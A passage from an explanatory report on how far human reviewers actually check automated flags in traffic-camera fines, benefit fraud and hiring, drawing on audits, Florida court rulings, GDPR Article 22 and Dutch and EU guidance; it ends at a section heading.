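Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases. Whether that is a lot depends on how often they would have made the same choice without the advice. The Commission's accounts differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they followed biased and fair systems equally often. These accounts can both be true, and neither suggests that overseers followed the AI blindly.

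More attention would not solve the problem found in this experiment. A reviewer may look carefully, form an independent view and still confirm a discriminatory recommendation because it matches the reviewer's own preferences or what the employer seems to want. The experiment also helps explain why the Allegheny workers did better. They were looking for errors in a score and had information that could reveal them, while a recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time may have no way of knowing that the system favours men.

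Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public, found the military participants less prone to the bias and attributed the difference to training in decision-making. People who enter a military academy also differ from the public in other ways, so training may not account for the whole difference.

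The same study treats automation bias and *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is useful, as separate problems. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. An agency that warned its reviewers about computer errors might simply make them reject more correct flags as well as incorrect ones.

### Why fast approval does not prove automation bias

A New Orleans officer who approved a citation in three seconds did not see the end of the video, so the officer cannot have discounted evidence there. This is not automation bias in the narrow sense. Complacency fits better, but so do causes that have little to do with the machine, such as the extra work it once took to reject a citation. Officers may also have known from experience that most cases were sound.

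Staff in Michigan could have confirmed fraud findings based on averaged wages without any automation bias, because averaging was agency policy. *What is Human in Judgment?* draws a similar distinction for armed forces, where senior commanders' decisions about how to use AI can cause harm even if the operator is unbiased.

To find out why reviewers confirm false violations, an agency could give them cases with known answers and change one condition at a time. If they make this mistake just as often without seeing the machine's verdict, automation bias is an unlikely explanation. If they catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, the low-prevalence effect is probably a cause. Recording which pictures they open would help distinguish complacency from the other causes.

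Such a test is practical for number plates because somebody can establish the right answer, but it is harder where people disagree about that answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, gives the example of fairness in hiring. An overseer and the system's maker may interpret fairness differently, so a court cannot simply compare the overseer's decision with a correct one. The analysis concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

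## What approval and overturn rates can show

Agencies rarely give their reviewers cases with known answers. Those that publish anything usually report how many flags reviewers approved and how many sanctions were later cancelled. Critics use the same figures and often treat a very high approval rate as proof of rubber-stamping. Neither figure can establish the detection rate, but each can rule out some possibilities.

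### One equation with three unknowns

Reviewers approve the right flags that they don't reject by mistake, plus the wrong flags that they miss. If *f* is the share of flags that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *r* the share of right flags that reviewers reject, the approval rate *A* is

*A* = (1−*f*)(1−*r*) + *f*(1−*d*)

An agency can calculate *A* from its own records, but it does not know the other three quantities, and many combinations of them give the same *A*. Suppose reviewers approve 99% of flags and never reject a right one, so *r* is zero. The equation then reduces to *f* × *d* = 1%, which fits all of these cases:

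| Share of flags that are wrong | Detection rate | Approval rate | Share of fines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| 2% | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 99% | 49% |

Suppose reviewers approve 99% of flags and never reject a correct one. If 1% of flags are wrong, the reviewers catch every error and nobody receives a wrong fine. If 10% are wrong, they miss nine errors in ten. If reviewers can also reject correct flags, a 99% approval rate is consistent with rejecting one flag in a hundred at random.

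The approval rate, *A*, sets an upper limit on detection. Reviewers cannot have caught more wrong flags than they rejected in total, so if *f* is the share of flags that are wrong, the share of those that reviewers caught, *d*, is at most (1−*A*)/*f*. The technicians in Hempstead approved 99% of the school-bus recordings they reviewed. If 5% of those recordings showed no violation, the technicians caught at most a fifth of the errors. An accusation of rubber-stamping therefore needs some evidence about *f*. A retired police director gave a little when he told Newsday that he had never seen a 99% approval rate, since his experience suggests that reviewers should usually reject more than 1% of such recordings.

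An approval rate of exactly 100% is less ambiguous. The Hempstead technician who approved 2,590 recordings and dismissed none either was shown no wrong flags or missed every one.

Comparing reviewers' approval rates also helps if the agency assigns cases at random. Each reviewer then receives about the same share of wrong flags, so large differences in approval rates must come from the reviewers. The comparison identifies the cases that a supervisor should look at again, though it does not show which reviewer is right.

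A low override rate also does not show why reviewers rarely overrule the machine. *How Context Matters*, a study of Polish job centres where caseworkers oversaw an algorithm that profiled the unemployed, argues that earlier research focused on the cognitive limits that make people rely too much on machines. It found that policy and other features of the caseworkers' setting also shaped their oversight.

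### Victoria's cameras

Since July 2023, the Australian state of Victoria has issued fines using cameras, much like Queensland's, that detect phones and missing seatbelts. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, covers the first 27 months, when the cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles and the police issued 188,493 fines. Out of every 1,000 vehicles, the AI passed 147 to human reviewers at the vendor, Jenoptik. Jenoptik passed 7 to the police, who issued fines for 6.

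The vendor's reviewers thus approved about 5% of what they saw, and the police approved about 86% (between 80% and 92%, given the rounding). Queensland's rates were similar, at 5% and 83%. This suggests that the two states use their cameras and reviewers in similar ways, but the rates could also be similar if reviewers in both states missed the same kinds of error.

The auditors concluded that the review process works well and reduces the risk of incorrect fines. The design of the process partly supports this conclusion. One Jenoptik employee makes a first check, a team leader confirms that the camera session was valid, and then two employees judge each image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides. Cases that remain uncertain go to the police, so some of the police rejections probably concern images that Jenoptik's staff had already doubted.

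However, the auditors reached this conclusion by reading documents, interviewing staff, watching demonstrations and observing reviewers at work. They do not list re-examining issued fines among their methods. They checked camera locations more rigorously, sampling 33 sites and finding that 15 had no accident records on file, although the police usually justified sites by their accident history.

The state's transport cameras also have performance targets, eight of which concern how accurately the cameras, the AI and the human reviewers identify offences. For some targets, the justice department relies on Jenoptik's self-reported figures without verifying them. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office also found that from March 2024 the department could not be sure which version of the AI software the cameras were running, a problem the department fixed in December 2025. A new version can change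 the share of flags that are wrong, so if the approval rate had moved during those months, nobody could have told whether the reviewers or the software had changed.

According to the auditors, the police have one incentive to be accurate because they bear the cost and risk of going to court when a driver contests a fine. This gives them a reason to reject cases they would lose, but much less reason to worry about wrong fines that drivers pay without contesting.

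#### What two independent readers could reveal

If the vendor records each person's first decision, Victoria's paired reviews can be used to estimate how many wrong flags reviewers miss, which is more useful than an approval rate. Suppose two people independently review the same 1,000 flags. Each rejects 50, including 40 that both reject. Each reviewer therefore caught 40 of the 50 errors the other found, which suggests a detection rate of about 80% for each. The estimated total number of wrong flags is 50 × 50 / 40, or about 62, of which the two reviewers together missed two or three.

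Ecologists use this calculation, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping. Here it assumes that every rejection was correct and that the readers' misses are unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful, because glare hides a belt from both readers. Errors that neither reader can see don't enter the calculation, so the estimated detection rate will tend to be too high.

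### New York's rejected speeding events

A high rejection rate can be as misleading as a low one, because readers may take it as proof of careful review. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation’s Speed Camera* (2024) found that the city's vendor, Verra Mobility, rejected 36.6% of the speeding events its cameras recorded in 2022 and 41.5% in the first half of 2023.

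Many of these rejections had nothing to do with whether the driver was speeding. In the first half of 2023, Verra rejected more than a million events because the number plate was missing, temporary or obscured. Rejecting these events makes sense because the city cannot issue a fine without identifying the car. But a driver who speeds with a covered plate has still broken the rule. By the definitions used here, the flag was correct, and rejecting it raises *r* and leaves *d* unchanged.

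City technicians review every event that Verra accepts, but they could not see the ones it rejected. The contract did not require Verra to give the city images of the rejected events, and Verra deleted them after 45 days. The city received only a summary of rejections by reason, based on close to 100 codes, so nobody at the city would have known if a code was wrong.

The auditors randomly selected 195 of the 424,528 events that Verra had rejected between 15 November and 31 December 2022. They judged 12 of the rejections to be wrong. Verra attributed another 11 to late information from the vehicle registration authority but could not document this. Some rejection codes were much less reliable than others. Of ten events labelled "No Vehicle Present", four showed a vehicle. Verra had used the code when a car was not in the lane the system reported, or when Verra could not tell which lane the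 car was in.

Those four cases are less clear than the auditors' verdict implies. A reviewer who cannot tell which car the radar measured has a good reason not to fine anybody, so some of the rejections may have protected innocent drivers even though the label was false. But the false label concealed the real problem. One camera in Queens recorded 702 events in December 2022 and produced 13 fines, while one in Brooklyn had 950 of its 1,031 events rejected. Most of these rejections also carried the "No Vehicle Present" code. Correct codes could have prompted someone to check how the cameras were set up.

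The New York City Comptroller warned that the sample results could not be projected onto all rejections, but estimated that the city lost around $865,500 over those six weeks. The audit's attention to lost revenue also shaped what it tested. It concluded that the city issued fines accurately, but the methods it describes include only a check of calibration certificates for 50 cameras and no comparable random sample of issued fines. The image sample could therefore reveal speeders who escaped fines, but not drivers whom the city had wrongly fined.

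The transport department accepted all eight recommendations, including regular checks of a sample of rejected events.

### When a city counts rejections as errors

Baltimore has used reviewers' rejections to measure how often its cameras are wrong. Maryland law makes a speed-camera contractor pay damages if more than 5% of the violations it submits in a year are "erroneous", meaning they appear inaccurate because of a technical factor under the contractor's control. The Baltimore City Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* (December 2018) reports that the transport department first told auditors it kept no records of such errors, but later supplied a figure of 2.9% for July 2017 to April 2018.

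The 2.9% figure came from dividing 24,237 errors by 810,606 violations. Of these errors, 24,226 were cases that police or transport staff had rejected during review, and the other 11 came from the ombudsman, who handles complaints about issued tickets. The 2.9% was therefore almost exactly the override rate.

The website TheNewspaper reported the number under the headline *Baltimore, Maryland Speed Cams Generate 24,237 Bogus Tickets*. But 24,226 of these were cases that reviewers rejected, so they never became tickets. If the rejections were correct, review worked in those cases. The city's only figure for wrong tickets that drivers received was the ombudsman's 11.

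Using rejections to decide whether a contractor owes damages also means that the contractor benefits when the police review its work carelessly. If 8% of the submitted violations are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of them, the measured error rate is 6% and the contractor pays. If reviewers catch only a quarter, the measured rate is 2% and the contractor pays nothing, although three times as many drivers receive wrong tickets.

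Baltimore showed some sign of careless procedure. The city required three reviews of each violation, with different people doing the second and third. The auditors found a citation for which one police officer had signed for both of those reviews.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that the jurisdictions it studied dismissed less than 4% of recorded violations, for reasons that include equipment errors, emergency vehicles and administrative review. That figure counts both faulty readings and correct readings of vehicles that were allowed to speed. Vendors usually hold the detailed records, and the evaluators needed several months to collect them. One jurisdiction could not provide any because of a contract dispute with its vendor.

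### Who objects

The overturn rate has a different weakness, since the people who object are not a random sample of those who received a sanction. Let *w* be the share of sanctions that are wrong, *p* the share of wrongly sanctioned people who object, and *q* the share of rightly sanctioned people who object. If the agency decides every objection correctly, the overturn rate is

*wp* / [*wp* + (1−*w*)*q*]

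This equals *w* only when *p* and *q* are the same, or when nobody or everybody was wrongly sanctioned. People who know they did nothing wrong are usually more willing to object, so the overturn rate will tend to exceed the error rate. An overturn rate of 50% fits a system in which half of all fines are wrong and everyone is equally likely to object. It also fits one in which 2% of fines are wrong, if 49% of the innocent and 1% of the guilty object.

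The overturn rate can also move in the wrong direction when an agency makes objecting easier. Suppose a city replaces a paper form with a short online one, while its fines stay exactly as accurate as before:

| | Paper form | Online form |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fines that are wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongly fined drivers who object | 20% | 60% |
| Rightly fined drivers who object | 1% | 10% |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 24% |
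| Upheld objections as a share of all fines | 1% | 3% |

The city is wrong as often as it was before the fall from 51% to 24%, and three times as many innocent drivers get their money back. A press release could still present the fall as an improvement in accuracy.

The number of upheld objections divided by the number of all sanctions is a better guide because it gives a rough minimum for the error rate. In the table, this minimum is 1% or 3%, while the true error rate is 5%. For Dutch scan-car fines, the minimum is about 10%, or somewhat less because some municipalities also cancel valid fines. Officials can also wrongly reject an objection from someone who is innocent but cannot prove it.

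The harder it is to object, the further this minimum falls below the true error rate. Contesting a $40 speed-camera ticket in Baltimore meant asking for a trial, and a morning in court can cost more than $40 in lost wages. The ombudsman's 11 errors among some 810,000 violations put the minimum at roughly one in 74,000, which is too low to be useful. In Poland, there could be no overturn rate because unemployed people could not appeal against the category the algorithm gave them, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, even though about a third fell into a group excluded from most employment programmes.

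If an agency knew what share of wrongly fined people object, it could correct for those who stay silent. For example, if 10% of fines were cancelled and half of the wrongly fined people had objected, 20% of fines would be wrong. But to learn that share, the agency would have to find wrongly fined people who never objected. Michigan did this when it re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings, whether or not the claimants had appealed. Most agencies could learn nearly as much by re-examining a sample of their cases.

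### Re-examining a random sample

Baltimore commissioned such a re-examination from the engineering firm URS in 2013. The city's speed cameras, run by Xerox until the end of 2012, had recorded impossible speeds, and The Baltimore Sun had documented errors at seven of them. Officials maintained that less than a quarter of one percent of tickets were wrong. The city kept the URS results secret, but *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates* (Broadwater and Calvert, 2014) reported on a leaked copy.

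URS checked the recorded speeds against evidence that did not depend on the radar. Each ticket had two photographs taken a known time apart, so the auditors could see how far the car had travelled between them. In half a second, a car at 20 miles per hour moves about one car length, and at 40 it moves two. According to *Maryland*, TheNewspaper's account of the audit, URS applied this test to 933 tickets from 37 of the city's 83 cameras and found 10.6% wrong and another 25.6% questionable. At one camera on Loch Raven Boulevard, 58% were wrong.

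Police officers were supposed to review such tickets. The vendors sent them about 2,500 a day, and two officers spent around three hours on them. The city's inspector general calculated that this came to nine seconds per ticket and judged it inadequate, according to TheNewspaper's *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*. Nine seconds might be enough to notice that a truck had barely moved between two photographs, but only if the officer knew to look for that.

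The 10.6% estimate of the false discovery rate does not depend on who objected, so it is far more informative than the city's own figure, but it still has several weaknesses. If URS had drawn the 933 tickets completely at random, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. TheNewspaper reports that URS instead took the first 26 tickets from each camera after 15 May 2012, while Broadwater and Calvert say the tickets came from a random day. Under either method, a camera that was badly aligned that week would have caused errors in most of its tickets, so the real margin is wider.

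Taking about the same number of tickets from each camera also gives a quiet street as much weight as a busy one. The Sun multiplied the 10% error rate by the 700,000 tickets issued in the 2012 fiscal year and estimated that 70,000 were wrong. That estimate would be right only if busy and quiet cameras had similar error rates and the 37 cameras were typical of all 83.

The city also disputed the standard that URS had applied. The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the document "inconclusive". According to Baltimore Fishbowl's *You May Go Cross-Eyed Trying to Figure This One Out*, the mayor, Stephanie Rawlings-Blake, said the firm was not qualified enough to do a complete review and that she had more confidence in Xerox's own audit. Yet the city had just rehired URS to monitor its cameras. The questionable quarter of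 the tickets is a more serious difficulty, because about 11% of the sample was wrong if all of them were valid, and 36% if none were.

A blind design would have removed some of the reasons to doubt the URS audit. The auditors knew that all the tickets had gone out, and the city used their findings in settlement negotiations with Xerox, where evidence of errors was useful. In a *blind re-review*, examiners receive a mix of approved and rejected cases without the first reviewer's decisions, so they can't defer to that reviewer or look for his or her mistakes.

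Including the rejected cases also makes it possible to calculate the detection rate. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of flags, and re-examination finds that 2% of the approved flags and 60% of the rejected ones were wrong. Of every 1,000 flags, reviewers approved 19 wrong ones and rejected 30 wrong ones. They caught 30 out of 49, so *d* is about 61%. They also rejected 20 of the 951 right flags, so *r* is about 2%. This calculation needs samples of both approved and rejected flags, but the auditors in New York sampled only rejected images, and URS in Baltimore sampled only tickets that had gone out.

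When errors are rare, the sample must be fairly large. To estimate a 2% error rate among approved cases to within one percentage point, an agency needs to check about 750 of them. In the example, even 1,000 approved cases would contain only about 20 errors, and chance variation in that number could put the estimated detection rate anywhere from roughly 50% to 72%. An agency that finds no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size. It would need 600 error-free cases to rule out a rate above 0.5%, six times as many as the New Orleans supervisor checked in 2024.

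Re-review also misses every error that leaves no trace in the file. To count these errors, the examiners have to collect new evidence, for example by phoning a sample of the people who paid. This makes each case much more expensive, so an agency might do it for fewer cases.

Privacy law limits how long examiners can wait before checking rejected images. Victoria's regulations require the department and its vendor to delete images within 24 hours if the AI rejects them and within 30 days if a person does, or within six months if they need the images for monitoring. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office found that the department had broken these rules by keeping some images too long while checking the AI's accuracy. Jenoptik had also kept images in its backups for seven years. Six months is long enough to check a monthly sample, but too short for an inquiry that starts after a scandal.

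### Planting cases with known answers

An agency can plant errors instead of searching at length for rare real ones, as airports do with fictitious weapons. A parking authority could take a genuine file and change the colour and make of the registered car. The altered file would go into the ordinary queue, and the system would record the reviewer's decision and cancel the case before any fine went out.

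An agency can identify a poor reviewer by planting only a few wrong flags. If it plants 13 and passes everyone who catches at least 10, the binomial distribution implies that a reviewer who catches 90% of such errors will pass about 97% of the time, while one who catches 50% will pass about 5% of the time. Examiners would have to re-review about 1,300 cases to find 13 natural errors in a queue where 1% of flags are wrong. Thirteen planted recordings would have added 0.5% to two days' work for the busiest Hempstead technician.

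Finer distinctions take more planted cases. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one with similar confidence takes around 130. That is a lot for one person but easy for a whole office, and 100 are enough to estimate an office's detection rate to within about 10 percentage points.

The agency also has to include flags it has thoroughly verified as right. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. The planted files must look ordinary, because reviewers who recognise them will slow down for the test and then return to their usual pace.

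Planting errors among the flags changes how reviewers work. If 10 of 1,000 flags are wrong and the agency adds 100 planted errors, the share of wrong flags rises from 1% to 10%. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this will make reviewers more willing to reject flags. If the agency keeps planting at that rate, reviewers will keep catching more errors, though they may also reject more correct flags. If it plants errors only during a one-month audit, the measured catch rate will probably be too high for the other eleven months. Planting thirteen cases among several thousand would affect reviewers much less.

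When an agency tests reviewers by planting errors, the kinds of errors it plants matter more than the number. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of misread plates but none of the cases in which the permit register is wrong. If the agency plants only misread plates, it will measure a 90% detection rate. But if misread plates make up 30% of real errors and register errors the other 70%, the true rate is 27%. The agency can learn the real mix by re-reviewing a random sample of cases with evidence from outside the case file. It can then plant the kinds of errors that reviewers could detect from the file, in their real proportions, and count the rest as missed.

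## When the law counts a human decision as real

To determine whether an official really made a decision, judges look at who had the power to decide and what that person did before confirming the violation. They rarely know the official's detection rate. In two red-light camera cases from Florida, the officers clicked the same "Accept" button after watching similar recordings. Only one driver escaped the fine, because of how the city had divided the work with its vendor.

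### One vendor in two Florida cities

In Florida, only police officers and trained traffic infraction enforcement officers may issue a red-light citation, but the law allows a city's "agent" to review the camera's images first. The cities of Hollywood and Aventura hired American Traffic Solutions for that first review. The company, now called Verra Mobility, also screens recordings for New Orleans and New York City.

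In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal sided with Eric Arem, who had contested a citation from the city. It held that Hollywood had unlawfully delegated its police power to its camera vendor. The vendor chose which images the officer saw, and the officer "merely acquiesces in the vendor's decision". The vendor also produced the citation, added the officer's computer-generated signature and mailed it without the officer seeing it.

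The trial judge, however, had found that the officer watched the video and concluded that Arem had committed a violation. The appeal court objected mainly that the officer depended on what the vendor decided to show her. It did not suggest that she had looked too briefly or missed anything.

Aventura cited Luis Torres Jimenez for turning right on red where a sign forbade it. He did not dispute the offence but argued that the city's programme was illegal. The Florida Third District Court of Appeal rejected his argument in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016), distinguishing Aventura from another city on the facts.

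| | Hollywood | Aventura |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's task under the contract | Decide whether the images meet the city's rules and would prove a violation | Hold back images that clearly fail to show a violation |
| Written guidelines from the city | None mentioned in the judgment | Detailed rules, such as which painted line marks the edge of the junction |
| Unclear cases | Vendor decides | Vendor sends them to the police |
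| Images held back | City never receives them | Police can open them, and a sergeant periodically checks the vendor's reasons |
| Officer's step | Views the recording and clicks "Accept" | Views the recording and clicks "Accept" |
| Printing and mailing | Vendor | Vendor |

Most of the differences concern the vendor. Aventura's original contract, signed in 2008, contained the wording that the court later condemned in Hollywood's. The city replaced that wording in July 2010, just after a new state law authorised the cameras. The new wording seems to have matched the vendor's practice, since a vendor representative testified that staff learned the rule "when in doubt, send it out".

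The Third District allowed vendor screening on four conditions. The contract, the guidelines and practice must leave the vendor no real discretion. The vendor must pass all close calls to the police. An officer must decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the driver committed the offence. That officer must be identifiable and carry out "a full, professional review".

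For the last condition, the court relied on testimony from Officer Jeanette Castro, who had issued the citation. She went through the video in court and explained that the light had been red for 5.7 seconds when the car approached the turn. The court also noted that Aventura's officers approved only 65% to 70% of the images they reviewed, and concluded that their review was "far from a mere rubber stamp".

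The approval rate is weaker evidence of examination than the court assumed. The vendor sent the police about 5,000 images a month. At that rate, officers rejected some 1,500 to 1,750 of them, so they did not approve everything. But the vendor had instructions to send every doubtful image and every event involving police cars, fire engines and other municipal vehicles. Officers could have rejected many of those at a glance and still missed most of the less obvious errors. Castro's testimony is better evidence of examination, although it concerned one clear case that she knew a court would scrutinise.

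#### What the state's highest court required

In 2016, Florida's Second District Court of Appeal sided with the cities in a similar case from Oldsmar. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the Aventura decision in *Jimenez v. State* (2018) and disapproved the Hollywood ruling where the two conflicted. According to the lead opinion, a vendor may sort images under the city's written guidelines and review them for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause.

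Only three of the seven justices supported that opinion in full. Three others wrote, in a concurrence to the Florida Supreme Court's *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State of Florida, etc*, that a city could let its vendor screen images however it liked, as long as only officers issued citations. The seventh agreed only with the result. So it is unclear whether a Florida city needs written guidelines, but the city does need an officer to make the final decision.

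These cases were about who may exercise the state's power, not how many wrong flags the officer catches. Jimenez complained that the vendor might screen out other drivers who also ran red lights. The justices compared this to an officer who stops one speeding driver and lets others go. An innocent driver's protection depends on how carefully the officer examines the images the vendor forwards. On that point, the Supreme Court's holding is less demanding than the Third District's, because it requires a trained officer to determine probable cause but does not repeat the Third District's condition of a full, professional review.

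### Token involvement under Article 22

European law addresses the quality of the human decision more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and protects the people affected.

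EU guidelines do not count token gestures as human involvement, because otherwise a click by an employee would be enough to evade the rule on solely automated decisions. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority AEPD, repeats the guidelines' example of a person who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result, which is still a solely automated decision. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

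In its advice to the finance ministry, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) added that an official who reviews a flag must know how the selection process works and how it influences the final decision. The official's agency must also be able to explain this so that the person flagged can challenge the selection in court. The staff who reviewed high-risk childcare benefit applications could not have met this standard, because nobody told them what had produced the risk score.

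Failing the test does not always make a decision unlawful. Dutch law lifts the ban for public bodies if the decision does not rest on *profiling*, which means using personal data to analyse or predict something about a person, such as their reliability. A tax office is profiling if it selects returns above a certain amount because it thinks large amounts are risky, but not if it applies a different tax rate above that amount because the law prescribes it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that even without profiling, other legislation has to provide suitable safeguards.

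#### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered an earlier stage of the process in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

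The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens summarises SCHUFA as a case about scores that a bank nearly always follows, which makes them in effect decisive. The same reasoning could apply to a flag that officials almost always confirm. But a high confirmation rate alone does not show whether a reviewer checked the files carefully and found most flags correct, or never opened them. A court would also need to know how the reviewer handled the wrong flags.

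The first selection can also have effects of its own. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, selecting a tax return for an ordinary manual check does not normally affect anyone significantly, even if the check takes some of their time. But if the tax office automatically stores the "risky" label or shares it for other purposes without a meaningful human check, the effect quickly becomes significant. A careful review of the return afterwards would not prevent that effect.

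#### Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said that its employees had made those decisions. The court was not persuaded that the employees had played much more than a symbolic part. Uber had to show that they had influenced the result, not just that they had been involved.

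The rulings also clarified which effects are serious enough for Article 22. According to the Dutch authority's advice, the automated decisions affected how much work drivers received, and therefore their income. Some involved accusations that could have led to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence. It also mattered that the decisions recurred, since each one could reduce the driver's earnings again.

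### The Dutch guide to meaningful intervention

On 23 July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published a guide to making human intervention meaningful. Its four parts cover the reviewer, the technology, the process and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), stresses that it is not a checklist, because much depends on the context.

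The draft's most useful questions are whether the reviewer has, or can get, more information than the algorithm, and whether the reviewer can correct or disregard the algorithm's data. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge which factors matter.

Its examples show why this extra information matters. An algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. Another algorithm treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. An address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. Reviewers limited to the data the algorithm used could still spot the misplaced comma, but they could not learn about the dentist's appointment.

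The draft also recognises that people can hesitate to trust their own judgment. After an interview, a recruiter might think an applicant lacks leadership qualities, then see that an algorithm gave their cover letter a 9. An impression is hard to defend against a number, even if the impression rests on better evidence. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens does not assume that more human discretion is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and can struggle to weigh many factors at once.

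When the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, released the final version of its guidance, it warned in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that time pressure or an unclear system can influence the reviewer's decision. The draft had also proposed that organisations test reviewers by counting how often they reject the algorithm's result and by giving them deliberately misleading cases, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). It said organisations should not shift responsibility for the system onto the reviewers.

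### Britain's new rule and the EU's AI Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines these as decisions without "meaningful human involvement". It permits most of them, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive information such as health data. Organisations have to tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

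An organisation therefore risks less in Britain than under the EU rule if it admits that its review is a formality. Under the EU rule, it may have to stop making the decisions. In Britain it can often continue if it offers these safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend that somebody examined each case. But people may get a proper human decision only if they notice the error and complain.

The British regulator's advice on checking reviewers resembles the Dutch draft. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, tells organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including what they considered and when they overrode the system. It also suggests testing the process on a sample of decisions and using "mystery shopping", which is similar to the planted cases in airport screening and uses deliberately misleading information to see whether reviewers will disagree with the AI.

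The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

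These duties do not apply yet. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Some flagging systems may never be covered, because a program that only follows rules written by people can fall outside the Act's definition of AI. Australia's method of dividing a yearly income by 26 is probably too simple to count as AI.

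The legal article *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. For example, neither sets a minimum detection rate. An organisation could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and plenty of information, and still not know whether that person catches one in ten wrong flags or nine in ten.

### Five tests and the records behind them

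These laws, guidelines and judgments overlap enough to yield five tests of a real decision, though not every source applies all five. The Florida courts mainly discussed authority and examination, while the Dutch guide focuses more on information and time.

| Test | Records that help to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to differ | Written powers, and how managers treat rejections | Whether reviewers feel free to reject a flag |
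| Competence | Training records and results on planted cases | Performance on kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Information | The data and pictures on the reviewer's screen | Whether the decisive fact lies outside the file |
| Time | When the reviewer opened and decided each case | What the reviewer did in that time |
| Actual examination | Which pictures the reviewer opened, and the reasons given | Whether the reviewer would have noticed an error |

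The information test is the easiest to check, because an auditor can look at what the reviewer sees on screen. A remote parking reviewer who sees only photographs and a register result will have more trouble passing it than an officer who visits the car. An auditor can check the time test with timestamps alone, and an officer in New Orleans who approved a 12-second video after three seconds would clearly fail it.

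Authority is harder to establish because a power granted on paper may be hard to use in practice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, warns that simply adding a person to the process guarantees nothing. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) highlights its example of Polish job centres, where advisers were formally free to override the algorithm that profiled unemployed people but often did not because of workload, poor training and pressure. In an example from the Dutch draft, an insurance intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in the customer's favour too often. A log of their decisions would show few payouts but would not record that instruction.

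Like review times, the other records make it easier to show that a review failed than that it worked. Written reasons can help, but a reviewer can choose a standard sentence from a menu after confirming the violation. Planted cases are the only item in the table that measures whether a reviewer stops errors, and the regulators recommend but do not require them.

Many organisations lack even the basic records. The Dutch authority asked the national tax office about the tools it uses to select people or tax returns for attention, and reported the answers in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025). The office used more than 100 such tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know whether there was any for a few others. The authority told the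 office to assess whether the reported intervention was meaningful. The office had carried out the GDPR's formal risk assessment for fewer than one in ten of the tools.

### Can oversight rules make a bad system look acceptable?

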